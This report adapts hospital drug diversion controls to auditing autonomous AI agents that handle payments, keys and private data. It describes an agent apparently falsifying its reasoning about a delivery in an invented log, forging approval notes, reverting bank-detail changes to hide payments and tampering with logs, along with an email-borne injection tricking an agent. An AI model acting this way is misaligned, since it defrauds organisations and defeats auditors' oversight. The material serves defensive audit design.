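# Lessons from hospital drug diversion controls for auditing autonomous AI agents

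## Drug theft by hospital staff and the comparison with AI agents

Drug diversion is the transfer of a drug from lawful to unlawful use. In hospitals, the term usually means theft by staff, who mostly steal controlled substances, which are drugs whose handling the law restricts because people can abuse them. Fentanyl, a powerful opioid painkiller, is the drug they take most often, according to *Drug Diversion in Health Care* (2023), a fact sheet from the Legislative Analysis and Public Policy Association, an American nonprofit that drafts model laws. Hospitals can't lock fentanyl away from staff, because staff have to give it to patients every day. Instead, hospitals try to keep track of the drug by logging each withdrawal, comparing the logs with patients' charts, having a second person watch the destruction of leftovers, and searching the records for odd patterns.

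Organisations that use AI agents have a similar problem. An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to pursue a task over many steps with limited human direction. Many agents need money, passwords or private data to do their work. Locks and passwords keep outsiders out, but they do much less to prevent misuse by a nurse or an AI agent with authorised access. Hospitals have dealt with this problem for decades, often with discouraging results, and auditors of AI agents might learn from both the controls and their failures.

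### The path of one vial

A hospital's record of a vial of fentanyl begins with a purchase order to a wholesaler. When the delivery arrives, pharmacy staff check it against the order and put the vial in a vault, the pharmacy's locked central store. In *Detecting drug diversion in health-system data using machine learning and advanced analytics*, Knight, May and colleagues (2022) compared wholesalers' shipments with hospitals' receipts because a courier or a pharmacist might take part of a shipment on the way in. A dishonest buyer can also remove both the purchase order and the packing slip, leaving no paper record that the drug arrived. The Legislative Analysis and Public Policy Association's *Drug Diversion by Healthcare Professionals* (2025) describes a pharmacy technician in Ohio who both ordered and counted the pills. The technician stole more than 16,000 oxycodone tablets and more than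 50 vials of fentanyl by placing fraudulent orders.

A technician carries the vial from the vault to a dispensing cabinet, a locked, computerised drug store on the ward that records who took what, when and for which patient. The technician can steal a vial by putting in nine and recording ten. Hospitals try to catch this with a blind count, in which someone counts the stock and enters the total without seeing the expected number, so they can't copy it.

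A nurse then identifies herself to the cabinet, selects a patient and takes the vial. *Diversion of Controlled Drugs in Hospitals* (Fan, Tscheng and colleagues, 2019), a review of 312 articles, lists several ways staff steal drugs at this step. They withdraw drugs for patients who have gone home or for cancelled operations. They also cancel a transaction after taking the drug, which leaves the cabinet's stock figure unchanged.

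The nurse who injects a drug at the bedside also writes the administration record, the chart entry for what dose the patient got, when and from whom. She can chart a dose as given but keep it, or she can use the fentanyl herself and give the patient saline from the same syringe.

Often the patient does not need all of the drug that was withdrawn, and staff must destroy the rest, which is called waste. If the doctor orders 50 micrograms and the vial holds 100, the other 50 are waste. Hospitals require a witness, a second member of staff, to confirm the destruction. But a colleague in a hurry may sign without looking, and even one who looks cannot tell saline from fentanyl as it goes down a sink. *Time and Motion Analysis of Controlled Substance Disposals*, a 2026 letter about one San Francisco hospital, calls disposal an "honor system". In a case described in CBS News' *At a Tennessee hospital,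 a nurse stole fentanyl and AI missed it*, a nurse anaesthetist admitted taking leftover fentanyl after operations from March 2025, once or twice a week at first and daily by June.

By now the vial appears in the wholesaler's invoice, the vault's inventory, the cabinet's log and the patient's chart. Reconciliation means comparing independent records like these to find quantities that are unaccounted for. A discrepancy is a difference between two records that should agree, or between a record and the stock. If the cabinet's log shows 100 micrograms removed and the chart shows 50 given and none wasted, 50 micrograms are unaccounted for.

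A discrepancy doesn't prove theft, since busy staff forget to write things down. Records can also balance when drugs have been stolen, because a thief can chart the missing amount as given to a patient. Hospitals often can't tell theft from a recording error, and 79% of the drug-loss reports from Canadian hospitals that Fan and colleagues cite are "unexplained losses".

### Who is harmed

When hospital staff steal drugs, patients may be left in pain. A nurse at a Yale University fertility clinic admitted drawing fentanyl out of vials and refilling them with saline, and seven former patients sued, saying they underwent procedures with little or no pain relief. Staff who steal drugs may also be intoxicated while caring for patients, and their tampering can cause infections. A travelling radiology technician with hepatitis C injected himself with fentanyl, refilled the syringes with saline and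 put them back for use, and nearly 50 patients caught the virus. According to the Legislative Analysis and Public Policy Association, a nurse in Oregon replaced fentanyl with unsterile tap water, and as many as 16 patients are suspected to have died of the resulting infections.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) lists 13 outbreaks of infection linked to diversion in a table covering 1983 to 2018. The cases in CDC's *Clinician Brief* add up to 222, of which 148 were hepatitis C and the rest bacterial infections of the blood. This total is a minimum, because hepatitis C can go unnoticed for years, and by then few people would connect it with a syringe in an operating theatre. The count also leaves out thefts that infected nobody, so it is a poor guide to how much theft there is.

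An earlier CDC review of six of these outbreaks found that in most of them the hospital did not suspect theft until many patients had been infected. According to *Thousands of patients put at risk by outbreaks caused by drug diverters*, three of the six workers responsible were technicians who had no authorised access to the drug they stole, but were able to take it because they were allowed in the room.

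Staff who steal drugs are often ill, and some die. *How big is the drug diversion problem?* (Tribble, 2019) reports on a study of 45,581 American anaesthesia trainees. Their programmes detected a substance use disorder in 338 during residency, and 28 of those 338 died before finishing residency. Hospitals also face lawsuits, and fines that have exceeded $4 million.

### How common theft is

Published estimates run from about 1% of staff to 15%. Part of the gap comes from counting different things.

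The low figure comes from Protenus (2023), a company that sells software for detecting diversion. It estimated that 1 in 100 healthcare workers are likely diverting drugs, apparently meaning at present. The estimate is based on public reports of incidents, but the company's announcement does not explain how it used them to calculate a share of the workforce. The high figure, from the 2023 fact sheet by the Legislative Analysis and Public Policy Association, is that as many as 10 to 15% of workers divert drugs at least once in their careers. Both figures could be correct, because if 1% of staff are stealing at any given time and the people doing it change over the years, the share who have ever stolen could be many times larger.

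The career figure is less reliable than it looks, though. The 2016 guidelines from ASHP, the American Society of Health-System Pharmacists, also give 10 to 15%, but for workers who misuse alcohol or drugs at some point in their careers. ASHP's 2025 update gives the same range for workers who have a substance use disorder. So the same range has been used for misuse, addiction and theft. An estimate of addiction was probably repeated until it became an estimate of theft, although the fact sheet cites a separate nonprofit, which may have had other grounds for the figure.

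*The opioid‐impaired provider* puts substance use disorders at 8 to 15% of American health professionals, but that includes people who misuse alcohol and have no need to steal hospital drugs. It puts opioid use disorder at only 2.8 to 5.4%. Even the opioid figure isn't an estimate of theft, since some people with the disorder get their drugs elsewhere and some staff steal drugs to sell.

Estimates based on counting cases are much lower. Tribble, who works for BD, a maker of dispensing cabinets, took 423 cases that a Cincinnati police task force documented among health professionals between 1992 and 2002 and scaled them to the US population, which gave 30,656 a year. ASIS's *The Dirty Secret of Drug Diversion* (2017) reports that the head of that task force, John Burke, later used data from Ohio facilities to estimate 37,000 diverters a year. Either number is about 0.2% of the workforce of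 roughly 16 million implied by the addiction figures above. These estimates are rough. Dividing by Cincinnati's population probably inflates the national total, because the city's hospitals treat many people from outside it, while a count of documented cases misses people who were never caught or reported.

Nobody knows how many hospital staff steal drugs. Thieves hide what they do, and Burke says that hospitals often let suspects resign quietly because they fear publicity. In a 2017 survey of 140 facilities, cited by Knight and colleagues, 65% of respondents believed that most diversion goes undetected. Incidents reported at US veterans' medical facilities rose from 272 in 2009 to 2,926 in 2015, but the totals alone don't show whether staff stole more or managers reported more. Melissa Schaefer, a CDC medical officer who co-wrote the review of six outbreaks, said that the country had no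 reliable estimates of how common diversion was.

An auditor can't tell how well the controls work without knowing how much misuse they miss. The sensitivity of a detector is the share of real misuse that it flags, and its specificity is the share of legitimate activity that it leaves unflagged. A hospital that catches ten thieves can't work out the sensitivity of its controls without knowing whether there were twelve thieves or two hundred. One way around this is a planted test, in which testers stage misuse that only they know about and see whether the controls flag it. Because the testers know how many cases they planted, they can calculate the share of those cases that the controls caught.

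### The ASHP guidelines

*ASHP Guidelines on Preventing Diversion of Controlled Substances* (Clark, Fera and Fortier, 2022) is the American Society of Health-System Pharmacists' current advice and replaced the 2016 edition. The guidelines are advisory, but many of the same practices also appear in American law.

ASHP's 2016 guidelines sort controls into three layers. Administrative elements cover legal compliance and who is responsible for the programme. System-level controls apply across the hospital: staff policies and training, technology such as dispensing cabinets, surveillance of records, and investigations. Surveillance includes peer comparison, which flags people whose behaviour differs from that of others doing the same work. Provider-level controls govern drug handling, from storage and chain of custody to waste disposal.

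Judging by pharmacist Ariel Clark's 2023 summary, *ASHP releases drug diversion prevention measures for health systems*, the revision keeps this structure, though she calls the third layer "individual-level". She writes that ASHP also recommends limiting access, keeping electronic records, tracking drugs between departments and individuals, and having a witness when drugs are wasted. *Insights from a National Survey on Controlled Substance Diversion Practices* (Bastow, Borrelli and colleagues, 2024) reports that the new edition names the hospital pharmacy as a high-risk area. Older programmes had concentrated on areas such as emergency departments and operating rooms.

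The Ohio technician's case shows why a hospital needs more than one layer of controls. Cabinets and witnesses on the wards could do little about drugs bought on fraudulent orders. The state pharmacy board blamed a lack of supervision, an administrative failure.

It is less clear how much these controls reduce theft. Of the 312 articles that Fan and colleagues reviewed, 94 were commentaries, editorials or reports and 44 were news items or press releases. Three were experimental studies and one was a randomised trial. The literature describes in detail how people have stolen drugs but has little evidence on which controls stopped them, so an auditor who adopts hospital controls is relying mostly on hospitals' experience rather than on experimental evidence.

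### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. A bill for 40 infusion pumps arrives by email. The agent opens the attachment, looks up the purchase order, checks the delivery records to see whether the pumps arrived, and instructs the bank to pay. Each step is a tool call, which is one action by an agent on an outside system, such as a payment, a file read or a command. The software that runs the agent keeps an agent log, a time-ordered record of its tool calls, their results and any recorded reasoning.

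A sensitive resource is anything an agent can reach whose misuse causes serious harm. The hospital's bank account, its suppliers' bank details and the password to the accounting system are all examples. For other agents, the sensitive resource might be computing power, patients' data or a live system that people depend on.

The agent could pay for pumps that never arrived. This might happen because a fraudster hid instructions in the attachment, because the agent skipped the delivery check to finish faster, or because training gave it an aim its developers did not intend. These causes have different remedies, but in each case the money leaves through an account the agent had permission to use.

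Like a nurse who handles drugs, an AI agent that makes payments for a hospital has a legitimate need for what it might misuse, so the hospital can't remove the access without losing the work. An improper payment is also hard to spot because it sits among thousands of proper ones and may look no different from them.

Like a nurse, the agent also writes part of the record that an auditor will read. The cabinet logs the nurse's withdrawal of a drug, and she writes down what happened to it afterwards. When an agent makes a payment, the bank logs it and the agent supplies the reason. An auditor can trust the bank's entry more than the agent's explanation, provided the agent can't alter the entry.

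An AI agent may also gain access it was never given, like the technicians who stole drugs they had no authority to handle. For example, an agent with permission to read a shared folder may find a password in it.

### When a hospital control transfers

This argument is by analogy, since the hospital studies measured people. A method that catches nurses stealing drugs may not catch AI agents misusing their access. The Tennessee nurse anaesthetist's thefts grew from weekly to daily over about four months, which gave the hospital many chances to notice. An agent might misuse its access only once, for a large sum. Copies of one agent might also all make the same mistake on the same day, leaving no normal copy to compare them with.

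A control transfers from hospitals to AI agents if the condition that makes it work also holds for agents. A resemblance between the two settings is not enough to justify copying it. An auditor has to find out why the control works on a ward, which is often not written down, and then check whether that condition also holds for the agent and the systems around it.

A blind count works because the person counting doesn't know the expected number. A hospital could ask its invoice agent to total the unpaid bills without giving it the figure in the accounts, but the count wouldn't be blind if the agent could look up that figure with one tool call. The hospital would first have to block that access, or give the count to a person or program that has never had it.

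## Deciding what to guard and who may have access

Hospitals have to give nurses access to fentanyl, but they can limit how much a nurse can withdraw, for which patients and for how long. Many of these limits are settings on the dispensing cabinet. The *Pan-Canadian Diversion Risk Assessment Tool* (2022), a guide from the medication safety nonprofit ISMP Canada, covers the main ones.

### How hospitals limit access

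ISMP Canada advises hospitals to stock each ward with only what it typically uses, and to choose packages close to the doses that patients get. A vial that holds more than the usual dose leaves excess drug. Fan and colleagues list this mismatch among the conditions that help staff steal, because it gives them a reliable supply. Smaller vials remove the leftovers and make the records easier to check, since an odd dose stands out when most doses are a whole vial. However, manufacturers don't always sell the size a hospital wants.

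The cabinet can also tie each withdrawal to an order in the hospital's computer system, so that nurses choose from a list of drugs ordered for the patient. This protects the drug only if someone other than the nurse withdrawing it wrote the order. *Unveiling hidden connections* (Francis, de Vries and colleagues, 2025) describes an emergency nurse who entered fake verbal orders in doctors' names, took the drugs from the cabinet and kept them. She did this at more than one institution before anyone caught her.

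In an emergency, a nurse may not have time to wait for a pharmacist to review an order, so dispensing cabinets have an override that releases a drug without the review. ISMP Canada recommends keeping overrides to a minimum and having the pharmacy check within 24 hours that each one matches an appropriate order. But staff also use overrides when there is no emergency, and if they do so routinely, an override used to steal a drug won't look unusual. *Automated dispensing cabinet overrides* (Paterson, Manning and Schmidt, 2022) found that non-emergency overrides were frequent in one children's emergency department.

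Personal logins let the hospital trace a withdrawal to one person. Some hospitals use fingerprints as well, because staff share passwords. The cabinet should also log people out quickly when they walk away, or it will record the next person's withdrawal under the previous user's name.

Hospitals also have to remove access when staff leave, and ISMP Canada gives them 24 hours to do so for staff who have lost their jobs or gone on leave. An American settlement announced in July 2026 is stricter. *One Noncompliant Healthcare System Is Remediating its Controlled Substance Deficiencies* (Houck, 2026) describes a health system that agreed to pay about $4.2 million to resolve allegations that it broke controlled-substance law over seven years. The agreement requires the system to revoke cabinet access immediately when someone leaves or is suspended, restrict staff to cabinets at the facilities where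 they are assigned to work, and check every six months that they still need their access.

### How the limits fail

A cabinet's list of patients can be out of date. Fan and colleagues describe cabinets that still release drugs for patients who left or changed wards more than 72 hours earlier. The settlement Houck describes requires the health system to compare discharge times with the times of recorded doses, which would reveal any dose charted after the patient had gone home.

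Hospitals also forget to remove access when staff change jobs. Pharmacy Purchasing & Products, a trade magazine, published an anonymised account of a pharmacy technician who became a ward nurse. She eventually noticed that nobody had revoked her pharmacy access, and began entering the hospital's satellite pharmacies after hours. She took used vials from the waste containers and pooled the leftover drug until she had enough to inject.

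Her hospital was probably not unusual. Bastow and colleagues, who work for the drug cabinet manufacturer BD, surveyed 66 people responsible for preventing diversion in American hospitals. Fewer than a third said their hospitals tied access to drug storage areas to work schedules. More than 40% said their hospitals audited keys and access only when they had a specific reason, or never. The respondents came from the mailing list of a drug diversion association, so ordinary hospitals may well do worse.

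Tighter limits have drawbacks even when they work. ISMP Canada warns that small ward stocks can delay treatment if a refill comes late. It also warns that a thief who can no longer take leftovers may take the patient's dose instead, which is worse for the patient.

### Scoring what could go wrong

A hospital can't guard every step equally well, so it has to decide where to start. One method is failure mode and effects analysis, in which a team lists the ways each step of a process could fail and scores each failure. *Controlled substance diversion in health systems* (Nolan, Zullo and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to diversion at an American academic health system.

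De Vries, Fan and colleagues (2022) studied two Toronto hospital pharmacies in *Vulnerabilities for Drug Diversion in the Handling, Data Entry, and Verification Tasks*. Observers watched 41 staff for 99 hours and broke each task into small steps. A team of pharmacists and human factors specialists, who study how people work with equipment and procedures, then identified 220 failure modes, or ways someone could steal or tamper with drugs at those steps. Two pharmacists scored each failure mode from 1 to 4 for both harm and likelihood, and the team multiplied the two scores.

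Francis and colleagues, who studied two Toronto emergency departments, rate a failure as low if the product of its two scores is 1 to 6, medium if it is 7 to 11 and high if it is 12 to 16. Only nine products are possible, so medium means 8 or 9 and high means 12 or 16. A failure must score 4 on one scale and at least 3 on the other to count as high.

A hospital could use the same method for its invoice-paying agent. The scores below are illustrative, and a real team would base them on its own payment records and its agent's permissions.

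| What could go wrong | Harm | Likelihood | Product | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent changes a supplier's bank details because of a fraudulent email | 4 | 3 | 12 | High |
| The agent pays for goods that never arrived | 3 | 3 | 9 | Medium |
| The agent copies the accounting password into a file that others can read | 4 | 2 | 8 | Medium |
| The agent pays the same invoice twice | 2 | 3 | 6 | Low |
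| An old version of the agent keeps its access after the hospital replaces it | 3 | 2 | 6 | Low |

Changing the bank details is the worst risk because one change redirects every later payment to that supplier. Paying twice is less serious because an honest supplier will refund the money. The hospital should therefore start with the bank details, and it can probably remove the agent's permission to change them. The agent has to read the details to pay a bill, but a member of staff can make any changes after telephoning the supplier. If that cuts the likelihood from 3 to 1, the product falls from 12 to 4.

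The product of harm and likelihood can be misleading on its own. De Vries and colleagues judged 34 of the 220 failures to be critical, and 25 of those 34 had scores below 8. They identified the critical ones with a decision tree, based on whether a failure could break the process by itself and whether the hospital could easily prevent or detect it. One critical failure was ordering more of a drug when the pharmacy already had enough. It scored only 3 (1 for harm times 3 for likelihood), even though the Ohio pharmacy technician stole drugs by placing fraudulent orders.

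The old agent that keeps its access is a similar case. It scores only 6, but an auditor should treat it as critical because nobody works with it any more and its actions are likely to go unnoticed.

Multiplication also gives the same score to a catastrophe that almost never happens (4 × 1) and a trivial fault that happens all the time (1 × 4). This matters more for agents than for nurses, because an agent could cause a large loss in one step. Pharmacists can also judge likelihood from decades of known thefts, but no comparable record exists for agents. It would be safer to examine every failure with a harm score of 4, however low its likelihood score.

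Another gap is that de Vries and colleagues scored each failure separately, as is usual with this method. An agent that can both add and pay suppliers could pay one that doesn't exist, even though each permission looks reasonable by itself. An auditor should therefore also score combinations of permissions.

### Access rules for an agent

The hospital's access rules apply fairly directly to agents, though some need to be stricter. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources on how to decide what an agent may do on someone's behalf. They argue that every consequential action should be traceable to a person, stay within what that person delegated, and be open to challenge afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three requirements.

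The equivalent of a personal login is a separate identity for each agent. If five agents share one account, the bank's log can't show which of them made a payment. And if an agent uses an employee's login, an auditor can't tell the agent's payments from the employee's.

An agent's access should end when its task does, just as a nurse's should end when she changes wards. Hospitals often forget to revoke access, so the hospital can issue the agent a credential, such as a digital key, that expires after an hour. The credential should also allow only what the task requires. The invoice agent's credential could let it read purchase orders and delivery records and pay suppliers on an approved list, but not add a supplier or change bank details.

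Agents also need a record of who delegated what, because an instruction may pass through several people and agents before it is carried out. Surapani and colleagues distinguish the person who makes a request, the organisation that runs the agent, the main agent, any helper agents it starts, and the tools they all use. Suppose an accounts clerk asks the agent to pay one supplier's bills for the week, and the agent starts a helper to check the deliveries. The helper should get permission to read the delivery records and nothing else. Authority should shrink at each handover. For each action, the record should show the chain of people and agents behind it, what the agent did and to which account, the limits it was under, and the time.

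Without these limits, the agent is prone to what security researchers call the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own authority on behalf of someone who doesn't have it. A fraudster can't pay himself from the hospital's account, but he may be able to trick the agent into paying him by sending it an email. Surapani and colleagues therefore want a check at every tool call, not just when the agent logs in. A valid credential shows which agent is making the request, but not whether the clerk asked for the payment.

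As with drug orders, the check is only as reliable as the document it uses. An agent that can create purchase orders can write its own justification for a payment, much as the emergency nurse did with her verbal orders.

Some exceptions will be necessary. A hospital might have to pay a new oxygen supplier on a Sunday, before anyone has added it to the approved list. A named manager could grant a permission that covers only that payment and expires that night, and someone else could review it the next morning. The agent shouldn't decide whether there is an emergency, since a fraudulent email could convince it of one. A next-day review is weaker protection against an agent than against a nurse. A nurse's override usually releases a dose or two, while an agent could make thousands of payments overnight, so the exception needs a cap on the amount.

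*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026), written by a security executive, reports on nine agents at work in a healthcare technology company. When the company audited its agents in March 2026, it found 12 keys to outside services in a single agent's start-up file. Any program on the same machine could also read the file that held all of the agent's stored credentials. The company fixed the four most serious problems the same day.

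Its longer-term plan is to keep the keys away from the agents altogether. A separate program, called a credential proxy, holds them. When an agent needs an outside service, it sends its request to the proxy, which checks the destination, adds the key, forwards the request and returns the answer. The agent never receives the key, so it can't leak it. Network rules also limit each agent to an approved list of destinations. An attacker who takes over an agent can still send requests through the proxy but can't steal the key and use it elsewhere.

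The company was still moving to the design that included the proxy, so Maiti's results don't show how well the proxy works. Maiti also says the deployment lasted 90 days, but the dated steps cover only about five weeks.

These limits have to be kept where the agent can't change them. Agents built with OpenClaw, the software that the company used, can edit their own instructions. Maiti considers written instructions the most brittle of the company's defences, because they depend on the model following them. A proxy that blocks a request works whether or not the model follows its instructions, just as a locked drawer works whether or not the nurse has read the policy.

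### What can be counted and what can be copied

When access limits fail on a ward, the hospital can still eventually find the loss by counting the drugs that are left. In February 2022, Cheshire Medical Center in New Hampshire told the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) that a nurse had stolen 23 bags of fentanyl solution from a dispensing cabinet. According to DEA's *Cheshire Medical Center to Pay $2 Million to Settle Allegations* (2023), the hospital later reported another 634 bags that it couldn't account for. At Massachusetts General Hospital, two nurses stole nearly 16,000 pills from its cabinets. The audit described in DEA's *MGH To Pay $2.3 Million To Resolve Drug Diversion Allegations* (2015) found discrepancies of more than 20,000 pills.

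Copying data leaves no such gap. If an agent sends a list of patients to an outsider, the list remains unchanged in the hospital's database. A copied password still works for its owner. Maiti cites an experiment by Natalie Shapira and colleagues in which an agent disclosed 124 email records to someone who had no right to them. Counting the emails afterwards would not have revealed the disclosure.

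An auditor should therefore sort an agent's sensitive resources by whether anything is missing after they are taken. Money is countable because a payment lowers the balance, and so is computing power if the provider meters its use. Private data, passwords and digital keys are copyable, so they can be taken while the originals stay in place. A live system, such as the one that schedules operations, doesn't fit neatly into either group, but an auditor can compare it with its last approved version to find unauthorised changes, much as a pharmacist checks stock.

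One theft can involve both kinds. If an agent leaks the password to a bank account, the hospital may not notice until someone uses the password and the balance drops.

Hospitals have dealt for years with the risk that someone will copy the password to a dispensing cabinet by watching a colleague type it. Counting passwords doesn't help, so some hospitals also require a fingerprint, which means a copied password alone won't open the cabinet. Short-lived keys do something similar for agents, since a stolen key stops working once it expires. A credential proxy goes further by giving the agent no key to copy and routing every use of the key through one point, where it can be counted.

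Private data is harder to protect this way. An agent that summarises patients' charts has to read them, and the hospital can't make it hand the contents back. The hospital can limit how many charts the agent opens and where it can send anything, and it can log each chart the agent reads. But the log won't show whether someone later passed the contents on. Access limits therefore matter more for data than for money, because a later count won't reveal a leak.

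### Whether to deny access altogether

When misuse is this hard to detect, it is better to deny agents access to much of what they can reach today. A computer can enforce a permission more consistently than a tired colleague would. The invoice agent has no reason to open patients' charts or change bank details, so the hospital loses little by refusing it that access.

But the agent still has to pay bills. Permissions can limit which suppliers it pays and how much, but they may not stop it from paying an approved supplier an ordinary amount for pumps that never arrived. Hospitals face the same constraint with drugs. Under ASHP's 2016 guidelines, a hospital's controls must still allow patients to get timely care and effective pain relief. De Vries and colleagues found 34 critical weaknesses in the two Toronto pharmacies they studied, even though both had locked vaults and dispensing cabinets.

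The hospital could let the agent prepare payments and have a person approve each one, which is sensible for large or unusual payments. With thousands of routine payments, though, the approver may start approving them without checking, like the nurse who signs for drug waste without looking. If the hospital restricts the agent's access too much, frustrated staff may lend it their own logins, and the hospital would then lose track of which payments the agent made.

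Removing unnecessary permissions reduces the number of things that can go wrong, but the agent could still pay for pumps that never arrived. To catch that, the hospital has to compare the payment with a delivery record that the agent didn't write.

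## Recording every access

A dispensing cabinet records some details of each withdrawal itself and relies on the nurse for the rest. A nurse who is stealing drugs can falsify the details they enter, so an auditor needs to know where each entry came from.

### What the cabinet records and what nurses enter

In *Automatic dispensing cabinets and governance of controlled drugs*, Lichtner, Prgomet and colleagues (2021) studied a cabinet that a children's hospital in Sydney installed in its intensive care unit in March 2019. About three months later, one researcher spent 54 hours watching staff in the medication room. The team also interviewed 19 nurses, three pharmacy staff and a manager. They read incident reports, checked the ward's paper drug registers and analysed the cabinet's log of every transaction in its first three months.

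For each withdrawal, the cabinet recorded the date and time, the staff whose fingerprints opened it, the patient, the prescriber and the drug. Staff typed in how much they discarded and how much stock remained. The patient's name is less certain than the time, because a nurse picks it on a screen. The log shows that someone chose that name, but not that the patient got the drug. The nurse also records the amount the patient received, in the administration record.

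The entries for waste were hard to interpret. Staff took 2,632 controlled drugs from the cabinet and recorded waste for 64% of them. For the other 36%, the log doesn't show whether the patient needed the whole dose or staff failed to record what was left. Staff made 81% of the waste entries as they took the drug out, so some may have recorded what they planned to discard before drawing up the dose. Nurses who forgot to enter waste had trouble adding it later, and one told the researchers, "I don't know how to do that."

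When a stock count didn't match the cabinet's figure, nurses had to enter a reason before they could clear the discrepancy. They usually entered "error", so the hospital learned almost nothing from the entries.

Even the user recorded by the login could be wrong. The researchers saw a nurse use the cabinet while the previous user was still logged in. The drawers for controlled drugs required two people's fingerprints, which makes using someone else's login harder, but one controlled drug had to stay in a fridge that opened without a second fingerprint.

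The cabinet also couldn't hold every controlled drug, so bottles of liquid, patients' own drugs and drugs awaiting destruction stayed in a safe with a paper register. Lichtner and colleagues warn of an "illusion of completeness", in which staff mistake the electronic log for a full account of the ward's drugs.

The cabinet recorded each withdrawal as it happened, whereas a nurse could take a drug from the safe and write it down later, or forget to. If a drug went missing, pharmacists could list everyone who had accessed it instead of questioning the whole shift. But the study covered one ward and did not measure theft, so it can't show whether the cabinet reduced theft.

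### How staff falsify records

Some thieves falsify records before they withdraw a drug. The emergency nurse who invented verbal orders had a matching order for each withdrawal, so the cabinet's log looked normal. A nurse may not need a fake order if the real one is flexible. When a doctor allows 50 to 100 micrograms of fentanyl as needed, the nurse can give 50, chart 100 and keep the rest. Fan and colleagues also describe staff who exaggerate patients' pain scores to make a larger dose look justified, and staff who withdraw a drug as both a tablet and an injection to hide the extra dose.

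If a nurse takes a drug and then cancels the transaction, the cabinet produces a false record, because it calculates its stock from what staff enter, not from what they remove. The stock figure stays wrong until someone counts the drawer. An automatic record is therefore reliable only for what the machine can detect.

Staff also forge signatures. Someone carrying drugs from the pharmacy to a ward can sign for the colleague who was supposed to check the delivery, so one person writes both names on the form. Fingerprint signatures make forgery harder.

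A record is most useful when the person it describes didn't write it and couldn't choose what went into it. This is usually true of the recorded time of a withdrawal, but not of the recorded amount of waste. Hospitals can't avoid self-reported entries altogether because, as Fan and colleagues point out, they can't provide a witness for every dose that a nurse gives. But they can check the nurse's entry against records from other sources instead of accepting it as proof.

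### Sorting an agent's records by who wrote them

The same rule applies to the agent that pays the hospital's invoices. The agent can't edit the bank's record, but it may have written part of it, such as the payment reference "40 infusion pumps". The bank stores that reference without checking whether any pumps arrived.

The agent log is independent evidence only if the agent can't alter it. The agent's end-of-day summary ("all invoices checked and paid") and its stated reasoning are self-reports, wherever the hospital stores them.

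*AgentTrace* (2026), a proposed standard for agent logs, keeps separate records of what an agent did, the reasoning it wrote, and the data it exchanged with outside systems. If the hospital mixed these records and the agent wrote that it had checked a delivery, an auditor could easily mistake that statement for a record of the check.

Agents could also falsify records in some of the ways hospital staff do. An agent could write "approved by the finance manager" in a payment request, which amounts to forging a signature. To prevent this, the manager should approve the payment in a system the agent can't write to, and the bank connection should check that system for the approval.

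An agent can also do the equivalent of cancelling a transaction. For example, an agent with permission to edit suppliers' bank details could change an account number, make a payment and change the number back. If the hospital saved a copy of the supplier list only once a night, the copies would show nothing wrong, so the log has to include every change as it happens.

In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) tested the security of four widely used agents by attacking them. An agent's later actions could undo the effects of an attack, so the researchers monitored the agent's activity from inside the operating system as it happened. The monitor could miss actions by other programs that the agent started, so they had to extend it to follow those programs too.

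### What an agent log should contain

The log below is an invented example in which the hospital's agent, AP-3, pays for the infusion pumps.

| No. | Time | Entry | Source | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14:02 | Clerk asks AP-3 to pay invoice 7731 | Accounting system | 5e1a |
| 2 | 09:14:10 | AP-3 opens the invoice: 40 infusion pumps, $86,000 | Agent software | c07d |
| 3 | 09:14:15 | AP-3 searches the delivery records: no delivery found | Agent software | 19b4 |
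| 4 | 09:14:19 | "Delivery confirmed, payment due" | AP-3's stated reasoning | 82f6 |
| 5 | 09:14:20 | Payment allowed: approved supplier, amount within limit | Permission check | d3a9 |
| 6 | 09:14:22 | $86,000 paid to the account ending 4410 | Bank | 70ce |

Someone who read only the agent's reasoning in line 4 would think the pumps had arrived, but line 3 shows that the search found no delivery. The permission check in line 5 didn't catch this because it covered only the supplier and the amount.

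A real log needs more detail than this. Besides the chain of delegation and the limits on the agent, Surapani and colleagues recommend that it include:

- the task that a person gave the agent
- what the agent sent to each tool and what came back
- the result of each permission check, and the rule that produced it
- links between each action and the information that led to it

The log should record what each tool returns to the agent, which is easy to overlook but may explain why the agent misbehaved. If a fraudulent email tricked the agent into changing a bank account, a log of its outgoing requests would show the change but not the email. The log should also include refused requests. If an agent tries six times to pay an unapproved supplier and is refused each time, the hospital loses no money, but someone should find out why the agent kept trying.

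*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes TRACE, a research system that records even more. It saves everything the agent software sends to the AI model before each step, so a researcher can see what information the model had. It also saves changes to the agent's memory and files. TRACE records both the model the researcher requested and the one the provider reports, because a provider may change which model a name refers to. If the hospital's agent suddenly began skipping delivery checks, an auditor could check whether the model changed on that date.

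The entries also have to be specific enough to interpret. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) tested an automated monitor on recordings of agents at work. In two harmful runs, the monitor missed the browser click it should have flagged. The recordings identified clicks by a number instead of the words on the button. An entry such as "Clicked element 14" may be accurate, but an auditor can't tell from it whether the button was "Cancel" or "Pay".

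Many organisations also can't connect an agent's actions to a person. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the company Strata and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their systems. They consider an action that used a valid credential but can't be traced to a person more dangerous than one that used no credential, because the first looks legitimate.

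Digital signatures can help an auditor trace the payment back to the manager. The manager signs the original task, and each agent that passes it on adds a signed record of what it delegated. But a signature shows only whose digital key approved the task. A manager who signed "pay this week's bills" may never have known about the pumps, and Surapani and colleagues argue that more cryptography can't solve that problem. This is another reason to have a person approve each large payment.

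### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

If an agent can edit its own log, the log is only the agent's own account of what it did. The usual protection is append-only storage, which accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change or delete old ones. Zhang and colleagues keep their logs in a separate environment, where agents can send entries but can't read or modify existing ones. An agent could still send a misleading entry, but it couldn't later remove the evidence.

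Many agents have no such protection. Pirch and colleagues found that most keep a simple log file, which a malicious tool can overwrite. They tested OpenClaw and three similar systems, using the recommended default settings where possible. In three of the four, an attacker could tamper with the log just by sending the agent messages. One of the three was IronClaw, whose developers had made security a main goal. The researchers counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts, so the result shows that tampering is possible, but not how reliably it works.

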